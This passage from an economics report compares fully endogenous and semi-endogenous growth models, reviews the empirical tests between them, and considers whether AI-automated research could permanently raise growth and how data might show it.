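| Workers' skills | Doubtful, since ten hours of study a week may add about as much skill for a beginner as for an expert |
| Ideas, as in the first models | Jones sees little intuition or evidence for it |
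| Population, as in semi-endogenous models | Plausible, because twice as many people have about twice as many children |

Jones cites this worry as a reason economists didn't take up several endogenous growth models from the 1960s. Solow wrote in 1994 that anyone who expected returns to capital to be exactly constant would have to "believe in the tooth fairy". But Solow's own model also relies on an exact condition, since it assumes that technology grows by a fixed proportion every year.

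The semi-endogenous condition is easier to accept, but it makes growth depend on birth rates. Dalgaard and Kreiner note in *Endogenous Growth* that much of the literature therefore expects falling fertility to end in worldwide stagnation. The original innovation-based models don't predict this, and Dalgaard and Kreiner argue that the case against those models is unwarranted.

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, goes through these conditions model by model. Past discoveries give researchers better tools, but they also use up the easy ideas. These two effects are largely unrelated, so Davidson sees no reason for them to balance in exactly the way φ = 1 requires.

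Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that steady growth always requires some condition to hold exactly. Davidson replies that some of these conditions are plausible. For example, doubling the factories, equipment and workers should double output, because the second set can do exactly what the first does.

Feedback can also hold growth steady. In a model by Oded Galor and David Weil, faster growth leads parents to have fewer children and educate them more. That leaves fewer people to produce ideas, which slows growth again. Davidson doesn't find this explanation convincing, because he expects fertility to keep falling, but it shows how an economy could return to steady growth after a deviation.

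Semi-endogenous models also require φ to stay roughly constant as technology advances, but it can take any value below 1. If φ drifted between −3 and ½, growth would vary without exploding or dying out.

### Letting firms restore the balance

Pietro Peretto has tried to find a similar self-correcting mechanism in the market itself. *Robust endogenous growth* (Peretto, 2018) describes a model in which growth is steady for a wide range of parameter values and the economy always returns to that steady growth.

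A simplified version, built for this report, shows how this works. Let Z be the average quality of firms' products, and let output be proportional to Z^κ. Each firm spends a fixed share of its sales on research, and the cost of a given percentage improvement in quality is proportional to Z. If κ = 1.2 and the number of firms is fixed, sales rise faster than this cost, so quality growth speeds up. If it starts at 2% a year, quality becomes infinite after 250 years.

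If new firms can enter and running a firm has a fixed yearly cost proportional to Z, rising sales attract entrants until sales per firm are back in proportion to Z. Research spending per firm then rises as fast as the cost of research, and quality keeps growing 2% a year. The number of firms per person grows by 0.4% a year, which absorbs the extra returns. Doubling research productivity still permanently doubles the growth rate.

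κ therefore doesn't have to be exactly 1, but the model may still need an exact condition elsewhere. Davidson suspected that it lay in the fixed cost, and Peretto confirmed to him that a fixed cost proportional to Z^0.9 would not produce exponential growth. In the simplified version, growth would then fall from 2% to 1.8% after 50 years and to 1% after 500 years, just as if φ were 0.9.

Davidson offers the possible defense that only a proportional cost may keep fixed costs from shrinking to nothing or taking up firms' whole budgets. This defense doesn't work in the simplified version, where free entry keeps fixed costs at a constant share of sales whatever the exponent. He also doubts that markets fragment as much as the model requires, since a few organizations dominate search engines, chip production and AI research.

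In *Super-robust endogenous growth*, Massari and Peretto (2026) extend the idea to increasing, constant or decreasing returns. Entry again adjusts firms' market shares until each firm faces constant returns to its own research. The model reduces to one equation for the growth rate of income per person, with a squared term that indicates which kind of returns the economy has. They fit the equation to a panel of countries since the Industrial Revolution and find increasing returns.

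An economy with increasing returns recovers more slowly the further a shock has pushed it from its steady growth rate. Good and bad shocks of the same size therefore don't cancel out, and the frequency and size of shocks affect average growth over the long run. (Both models still have the excess-variety problem.)

In the model of Aghion and colleagues, the exact condition is that new products start at a fixed fraction of average quality.

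### When the semi-endogenous part is indispensable

Guido Cozzi asks what happens if both mechanisms operate at once. Cozzi (2023), in *Semi-Endogenous or Fully Endogenous Growth?*, writes the growth of technology as

growth rate of A = F(G_semi, G_full)

with G_semi = X^λ / A^(1−φ) and G_full = (X/L)^λ

G_semi is the growth rate in a semi-endogenous model, leaving out constants. G_full depends only on the share of people who do research, as in a fully endogenous model whose product range grows with the population. F can be any function that rises with both. Earlier hybrids added or multiplied the two, but Cozzi's results don't depend on the form of F. The equation describes the whole world, because a single country can import ideas.

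Cozzi's first proposition assumes that the semi-endogenous part is indispensable, meaning that F is zero whenever G_semi is zero. Any steady growth rate must then be the semi-endogenous one, λn/(1−φ), however strong the other part is.

In a steady state the share of people doing research is constant, so G_full is constant. Total growth is then constant only if G_semi is too, which requires technology to grow at the semi-endogenous rate. If technology grows faster than that, G_semi shrinks, and G_full can't offset the decline because it doesn't depend on the level of technology. This holds whether or not the fully endogenous part is also indispensable.

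The proposition doesn't say how long this takes. Suppose F multiplies the two parts, with G_semi raised to a power w and G_full to the power 1−w. Research input grows 1% a year, λ = 1 and 1−φ = 3.1. The table, calculated here, shows what a doubling of research productivity does:

| Weight of the semi-endogenous part (w) | Years until half the extra growth has faded | Final gain in technology |
|---|---|---|
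| 1 | 41 | 1.25 times |
| ½ | 81 | 1.56 times |
| 0.1 | 405 | 9.4 times |

If the semi-endogenous part has a weight of a tenth, it still determines the long-run growth rate, but the fully endogenous model would be more accurate for centuries.

Cozzi proves that the result still holds if there is a third, undiscovered source of growth, as long as that source's contribution is constant in the steady state. AI that kept improving itself wouldn't meet that requirement.

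Policy can also affect long-run growth. Jones points out that a research subsidy may lead people to do more research and have fewer children, which lowers long-run growth. In Cozzi's 1997 model, steering researchers toward fields where past ideas help more can change the long-run rate.

Cozzi argues that the semi-endogenous part must be indispensable if, for a given stock of ideas, fewer researchers always produce fewer new ideas. Suppose it weren't, and the population halved while the share in research stayed the same. G_full wouldn't change, so once G_semi had faded away, half as many researchers would produce as many new ideas as before.

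Cozzi's test comes close to assuming its answer, because it relies on the premise that the average level of technology advances more slowly with half as many people. Defenders of fully endogenous models deny this. In those models, half as many people work on half as many products, so the total number of improvements halves while each product improves as fast as before.

### When growth has a fully endogenous floor

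Cozzi's second proposition covers the case where the economy can grow without the semi-endogenous part. Its growth then has a floor, F(0, G_full), which is the rate that the fully endogenous part sustains alone. The long run is fully endogenous if and only if the population grows no faster than

n̄ = floor · (1−φ) / λ

The long-run growth rate is the higher of the floor and λn/(1−φ). If the floor is higher, technology advances too fast for growth in the number of researchers to sustain G_semi, which shrinks toward zero, and total growth settles at the floor. If the floor is lower, G_semi grows until total growth reaches λn/(1−φ).

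With a floor of 1.5%, λ = 1 and 1−φ = 3.1, the threshold is 4.65% a year. Population growth of 1% a year could sustain technology growth of only 0.32% through the semi-endogenous part, which is well below the floor, so the floor applies. Subsidies that draw more people into research raise both the floor and the threshold.

In either case research gets less productive as the number of researchers rises, so evidence that ideas are getting harder to find can't show which mechanism dominates in the long run.

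### Replacing population growth with machine growth

If machines do the research, their growth rate replaces n in the formula. This extension is this report's own, and it requires the product range to grow in step with machine research, because otherwise research per line would rise and G_full wouldn't stay constant. The economy then leaves the fully endogenous regime when research input grows faster than about 4.7% a year. The number of researchers in rich countries grew 4.1% a year between 1981 and 2003, just below that threshold. The stock of AI chips has recently grown far faster.

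The table shows long-run technology growth, and how much of a growth effect a doubling of research productivity has if it doubles the floor from 1.5% to 3%:

| Growth of research input | Long-run growth | Long-run growth after the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 4.65% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 6% | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| 12% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

Faster accumulation raises growth but makes it less sensitive to research productivity. When accumulation is 12% a year, doubling research productivity has only a level effect, whereas at 1% it would permanently double the growth rate of the same economy.

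The switch takes decades. Suppose growth is the sum of the two parts, and the semi-endogenous part contributes 0.5 percentage points of today's 2%. If research input began growing 10% a year, technology growth would rise to 2.4% after 20 years, 3.0% after 50 and eventually 3.2%. If research input then slowed to 2.5% a year, half of the growth above the floor would disappear within about 12 years.

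### What feedback from output changes

Cozzi assumes that population growth is exogenous and the research share is constant, and each result holds only if a steady state exists. The first assumption is reasonable for people, because population growth doesn't depend much on last year's output, but not for machines, which an economy buys with its output.

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) describes this feedback in a semi-endogenous model, where making capital more productive in research permanently raises the economy's growth rate. So even when the semi-endogenous part is essential, the long-run growth rate is no longer simply λn/(1−φ).

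If people still make the goods, the feedback also makes it hard to stay above the 4.65% threshold, because the stock of machines can grow in the long run only as fast as output. Output grows at the sum of the technology and population growth rates, which is 2.5% a year at the 1.5% floor with 1% population growth. Exceeding the threshold in the long run would take population growth above 3.15% a year. A boom in chip building can push machine growth above 4.65% for a while, but only by taking a rising share of output, which can't go on forever.

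Machines that keep getting better can make up the difference. Jones and Tonetti's estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people is a rough guide. If research machines improved by 3.6% a year on top of their growing numbers, research input would grow 6.1% a year at the floor, and the economy would cross the threshold. Technology growth would settle at about 2.2%. (These are derivations made here, and they assume that the improvement in machines continues at a constant rate.)

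With a constant population and no such separate improvement, the floor drops out of the comparison altogether. Research input then grows σ/(1−α) times as fast as technology, and the threshold is (1−φ)/λ times the growth rate of technology. The economy crosses it only if

[σ/(1−α)] · [λ/(1−φ)] > 1

which is the condition Γ > 1 for fully automated research. If Γ is below 1, the semi-endogenous part fades and growth settles at the floor, whether that is 0.5% or 5%. If Γ is above 1, growth explodes, and Cozzi's propositions no longer apply because there is no steady state.

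## Evidence on which mechanism operates

Data could show, in principle, whether growth has a floor of this kind. In a fully endogenous model, growth stays steady as long as research intensity (research input relative to the number of products or the size of the economy) does, while in a semi-endogenous model, growth stays steady only if research input keeps growing at a steady rate. The clearest test would be an economy whose research intensity stayed the same for decades while its research input grew more and more slowly. If its growth did not slow, that would be strong evidence against the semi-endogenous model.

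Between 1950 and 2000, the number of researchers in the United States grew more and more slowly, and productivity growth showed no lasting trend. Fully endogenous models can explain this if research intensity is measured by spending on research and development, which stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of GDP every year from 1957 on. But the share of American workers doing research roughly tripled over much the same period, and if intensity is measured that way, these models predict that growth should have risen. Much of the dispute in the statistical literature is over which measure to use.

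### Tests that favor the fully endogenous models

Nobody counts product lines, so Laincz and Peretto (2006), in *Scale effects in endogenous growth theory*, used the number of establishments (individual plants, shops and offices) instead. In American data from 1964 to 2001, employment and the number of research workers both rose, but neither rose per establishment over the long run. Models with a growing product range predict this pattern. Productivity growth also went together with the number of workers per establishment and, with one exception, had no clear connection to growth in employment or research employment.

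The data show that the number of establishments has kept pace with the workforce. But one factory can make dozens of products, so the data are weaker evidence on whether research per product has stayed the same.

Ha and Howitt tested the semi-endogenous prediction more directly. The number of researchers in five large rich economies, including the United States, grew by an average of 4.7% a year between 1950 and 2000, but that growth rate fell by about 0.14 percentage points a year. American productivity growth averaged 1.4% and hardly changed.

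Suppose productivity was growing 1.4% a year in 1950 and researcher numbers then followed Ha and Howitt's trend. With λ = 1 and the American estimate of 1−φ = 3.1, the semi-endogenous model predicts that growth rises to about 1.9% in the late 1960s and falls to 1.2% by 2000 (calculated here). Actual growth did nearly the reverse, slowing between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s and then picking up. The evidence against the model is therefore the shape of the path rather than the total change over the fifty years, which the model also predicts to be small because it adjusts so slowly.

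Ha and Howitt also used cointegration tests, which ask whether two series that both drift over time keep a fixed long-run relationship with each other. A semi-endogenous model implies such a relationship between the level of productivity and the amount of research input, but they found none with any of three measures of research input. The fully endogenous model needs research intensity to be stationary, meaning that it returns to the same average after a disturbance, and their tests indicated that all seven of their measures of intensity were. They caution that failing to find a relationship doesn't show that there is none.

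In their last test, they fitted the fully endogenous and semi-endogenous models to data up to 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995, then used each to forecast productivity up to 2000, given the actual research figures. The semi-endogenous model had the larger error in 11 of 12 comparisons, and its average error was almost twice as large, because it kept predicting a slowdown that didn't happen.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. When Ha and Howitt fitted the models to the whole period, neither did much better than a straight line, which is Solow's model with technology growing on its own. The forecasts also end in 2000, in the middle of a productivity boom. American productivity growth slowed again from the mid-2000s, so a comparison that ran until 2015 might have given a different result.

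The comparison of trends also depends on a judgment about whether to count military and space research, which made up more than half of American research spending in some years and grew fastest in the 1950s and early 1960s. Without it, research spending rises steadily as a share of GDP, which counts against the fully endogenous model, and the slowdown in the growth of the number of researchers mostly disappears, which supports the semi-endogenous one. Ha and Howitt acknowledge that civilian research fits the semi-endogenous trends better, but they still find that the fully endogenous model forecasts better and does better in cointegration tests. They argue against dropping military research because so much of the computer and aircraft industries grew out of it, which seems right.

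*Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models* (Madsen 2008) covers a much longer period, with data on 21 rich countries from 1965 to 2004 and 14 from 1900 to 2004. Research and the size of the economy moved together, as the fully endogenous models require, while the evidence for a long-run link between productivity and research input was weak. In most of the regressions, growth was higher where research intensity was higher, but faster growth in research input made no clear difference. This is a better test than fifty years of American data because most one-off gains fade within a century. However, no country has research spending statistics going back to 1900, so the long series rely on patents.

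### What Herzer found wrong with the tests

Herzer reviewed 17 studies that tested fully endogenous and semi-endogenous models against each other. Nine supported the fully endogenous models and one supported the semi-endogenous model. Three supported a hybrid in which φ is below 1 and the product range grows more slowly than the population. Three supported none of these models, and one gave evidence against the semi-endogenous model without clearly supporting the fully endogenous one.

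Long-run growth in the hybrid still depends on population growth, and a one-off gain in research productivity has only a level effect. On whether automated research raises the long-run growth rate for good, the count is therefore nine studies against four. The nine aren't independent, because Madsen is an author of five of them, and Peretto and Howitt, who built some of the models being tested, are authors of two others. Their results may still be right, but they are less reassuring than the same answer from nine separate teams.

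According to Herzer, all 17 studies have at least one serious fault. The most common is using patents to measure ideas. The American stock of patent applications grew 2.8% a year between 1980 and 2014. By his equations, this should have raised output per worker by about 4.3% a year, but output per worker rose 1.6% a year.

Some studies interpolated across long gaps in their research data. One study of Asian economies, for example, had no Chinese figures for 1961 to 1977. Such gaps can hide a real relationship between productivity and research. Other studies adjusted research spending for inflation with a general price index, although researchers' wages and equipment prices don't rise at the same rate as other prices.

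Herzer's best example is a test of whether research intensity is stationary. Such tests have to allow for the influence of earlier years, and the researcher chooses how many. Herzer applied one to Jones's figures for the share of American workers doing research, which tripled between 1950 and 1993. With one earlier year, the number given by standard selection rules, the test classified the series as stationary. With four, it classified the series as nonstationary. The first result would mean that the tripling was a temporary departure from a constant average, so these tests don't provide strong evidence.

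Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the same results. *Semi-endogenous versus fully endogenous growth theory* (Barcenilla-Visús, López-Pueyo and Sanaú-Villarroya, 2014) reports strong support for the semi-endogenous model in ten manufacturing sectors in six countries from 1979 to 2001. Herzer thinks the estimates contradict both models, because several coefficients have the wrong sign. The mechanism may also differ between industries. *Accounting for Productivity Growth* finds the fully endogenous pattern in South African chemicals, machinery and steel, but not in the country's other manufacturing sectors.

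### Herzer's own results

Herzer ran his own tests, measuring research by the number of researchers instead of spending or patents and using only years with actual data. His sample covered the United States from 1981 to 2014 and included 500 observations for 19 other OECD countries. The share of workers doing research rose in every country, but productivity growth showed no lasting increase in any of them.

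His tests showed a long-run relationship between productivity and the number of researchers, but none between the number of researchers and total employment. Both results favor the semi-endogenous model. A 1% increase in the number of researchers was eventually associated with 0.37% higher productivity in the United States and 0.17% higher productivity in the other countries.

This is probably the most careful test of the group, but it covers only thirty-four years, and over a period that short almost any smoothly rising series can appear to have a long-run relationship with productivity. The result also depends on measuring research by the number of researchers. When Herzer instead used research spending, adjusted with the general price index, his tests supported neither model. He blames the price index, which is plausible, but defenders of the fully endogenous models could equally argue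 that the researcher counts are the faulty measure.

Herzer also tries to estimate λ and φ separately, and gets 0.13 and 0.66 for the United States. These estimates deserve less weight than the 0.37 because his regression uses the growth rate of productivity where the idea equation calls for the logarithm of that rate. By this report's calculation, with productivity growing about 1% a year, correcting for this would multiply his λ by about a hundred, to 13, but λ can't be more than 1. The regression is probably picking up short-run swings in productivity that have little to do with ideas getting harder to find.

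### Growth per researcher in chips, crops and medicine

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) chose fields where progress is easy to measure and divided the growth rate by the number of researchers, rather than looking for statistical relationships in national data. They call the result research productivity, but it differs from δ because it falls when ideas get harder to find even if δ stays constant, so "growth per researcher" is a safer name.

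Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so growth per researcher has fallen by about 7% a year. Bloom and colleagues put the decline at about 5% a year for crop yields and found a similar rate for improvements in survival from cancer and heart disease.

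*Big ideas are getting harder to find* (2017), a Stanford University release about an earlier version of the paper, reports that research productivity also fell at publicly traded American companies, by an average of about 10% a year. More than 85% of the companies showed steady, rapid declines while their research spending rose.

This evidence is a direct problem for models with a growing product range. These models can explain why growth per researcher falls in the whole economy, but not why it falls within a single product. Chips and corn are about as close to single products as the data allow.

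With λ = 1, the idea equation implies that growth per researcher falls by (1−φ)% whenever technology improves by 1%. Dividing the rate at which growth per researcher falls by the rate at which technology improves therefore gives an estimate of 1−φ. The estimate is 3.1 for the whole American economy and 0.2 for chips (7% divided by 35%). Ideas for chips are getting harder to find quickly each year, but chips improve so fast that each 1% improvement adds little difficulty.

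Estimates from the other studies give a sense of how uncertain the 3.1 is:

| Estimate | Eventual gain in productivity from 1% more research | Implied 1−φ if λ = 1 | Eventual gain from doubling research input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, United States | 0.32% | 3.1 | 25% |
| Ha and Howitt, United States | 0.26% | 3.8 | 20% |
| Herzer, United States | 0.37% | 2.7 | 30% |
| Herzer, 19 other countries | 0.17% | 6.0 | 12% |

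The last two columns are this report's own conversions, and they are only roughly comparable because the studies measure productivity differently. Ha and Howitt calculated their figure only to give both models the same number of free parameters when fitting them to the whole period, and their own tests found no such long-run relationship. Still, if the semi-endogenous model is right, the American estimates imply level effects of fairly similar size. The effect would be about half as large in the other countries, perhaps because much of their technology comes from research done abroad.

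Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) quotes the abstract of a more recent study that questions whether ideas are getting harder to find. The study follows the patents of all American firms over 45 years. It finds that patents per unit of research input have been rising and that the link between a firm's patents and its labor productivity growth has been fairly steady.

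Herzer's objection to patents applies here, because a firm can get more patents by dividing the same ideas into smaller pieces. But even if the finding is right, it doesn't justify assuming that φ = 1. A in the idea equation is the level of technology that raises output, so if firms produce as many ideas as ever but get less growth overall, the equation still has φ below 1. The finding would matter for AI, though, because if the difficulty lies in turning ideas into growth, AI systems that produce more ideas won't help as much as the number of ideas suggests.

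### Why falling growth per researcher doesn't settle it

Economists on both sides now accept much of this evidence but draw opposite conclusions from it. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) cites the declines as background for a new semi-endogenous model, in which more efficient research has only a level effect. Aghion and colleagues start from the same declines but allow policy to change long-run growth.

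Their model can even produce declines in growth per researcher of about the right size, although its calibration didn't target them. In the US calibration, a product that still has ideas left improves by 4.4% a year, while the average product improves by 1.7%. The further a product gets ahead of the average, the more developers it needs to keep improving at the same pace. At θ = 4, the number of developers has to rise by about 8% a year (derived here from their equations), so growth per researcher inside a typical firm falls by about 8% a year until the firm's ideas run out. Bloom and colleagues found declines of 7% a year for chips and 10% for companies.

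This supports the model, though chips fit it less well than companies do. The chip industry has replaced its products many times since the early 1970s, and in the model each replacement should create new room for improvement. Yet the industry's growth per researcher kept falling. Either chips count as one very long-lived product, or a new generation of products restores less room for improvement than the model assumes.

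In Cozzi's hybrid model, too, growth per researcher falls whichever mechanism sets the long-run rate.

A better test would compare today's new fields with older fields when they were new. If ten researchers working on a new kind of product today can improve it as fast as ten researchers could improve a new kind of product in 1960, then new products restore the opportunities that old ones lose. If each new field starts out harder than the last, the semi-endogenous model is right about the economy as a whole. The evidence from Bloom and colleagues comes mostly from fields that are decades old, where both models predict that progress gets harder.

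### What data on AI in research can show

AI seems to offer the experiment that these studies lacked. If it raises research productivity quickly and substantially, economists could observe whether growth stays higher. The first difficulty is determining how much research productivity has risen.

Most current figures measure tasks. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March and 46% in October. If those shares held for all research tasks, machines were plentiful, and researchers could move freely to the remaining work, research effort in the task model of Aghion, Jones and Jones would have doubled in seven months with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of ½, and risen by about two thirds with an elasticity of 0.3 (calculated here). That would be close to the doubling in the opening question.

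None of those conditions is likely to hold exactly. Research projects also include tasks that take weeks, which agents probably complete less often, and someone has to check the results. OpenAI's work is unusually easy to automate, and most research happens elsewhere, so a doubling at OpenAI might be a gain of a few percent for the country.

Official statistics will also have trouble measuring the change. Herzer recommends counting researchers, but that count leaves out AI agents. If agents did half of the world's research, productivity would rise faster than the number of researchers could explain, and a semi-endogenous economy with a rapidly growing research effort would look like one where each researcher had become much more productive. Spending figures include computers, but the price of computing falls so fast that adjusting the figures with a general price index would badly understate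 how much research the money buys. Building data centers also raises GDP growth while construction continues, whether or not the research done in them yields new ideas.

Even if economists solved all of these problems and knew for certain that δ had doubled once, they would still need decades of data to tell the two models apart. In the earlier example, growth jumps from 1% to 2% in both models and then fades in the semi-endogenous one. American productivity growth typically differs from its average by about 1.5 percentage points in any one year. With that much variation, distinguishing the two paths with the usual statistical confidence would take about 33 years of data, even if economists knew that growth would otherwise have been exactly 1% (this report's calculation, treating each year's variation as independent).

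Checking only whether growth is fading is a less reliable way to tell which mechanism operates. Growth in the semi-endogenous economy averages 1.5% in the first thirty years and 1.15% in the next thirty, and chance alone would often produce a difference of about that size.

Evidence could come much sooner from individual fields, especially fast-moving ones. Suppose the number of chip researchers stays constant and AI doubles what each of them achieves, raising growth in chip density from 35% to 70% a year. With 1−φ = 0.2, growth would fall back to about 41% after five years and 29% after ten. If φ were 1, growth would stay at 70%. Engineers measure chip density precisely, so a difference of that size would be easy to detect.

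But this would only show that the gain fades within one field, which Aghion and colleagues already expect. Whether it fades across the whole economy depends on how many new products firms launch and how much those products can be improved. The average size of establishments might help show which is happening. If AI halved the cost of research into both new products and improvements in their model, which has only a level effect, the average American establishment would shrink from about 18 employees to about nine. If AI mainly made improvements cheaper, establishments would get larger and economic growth would stay higher. Establishment size is less noisy from year to year than productivity growth, so a change could be visible within a decade or two.

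Shrinking establishments would be only indirect evidence, since they might shrink just because AI does work that employees used to do. Counting products directly would be better. Laincz and Peretto had to use establishments in 2006 because nobody had a product count, and economists who want to know how AI affects long-run growth have good reason to start one.
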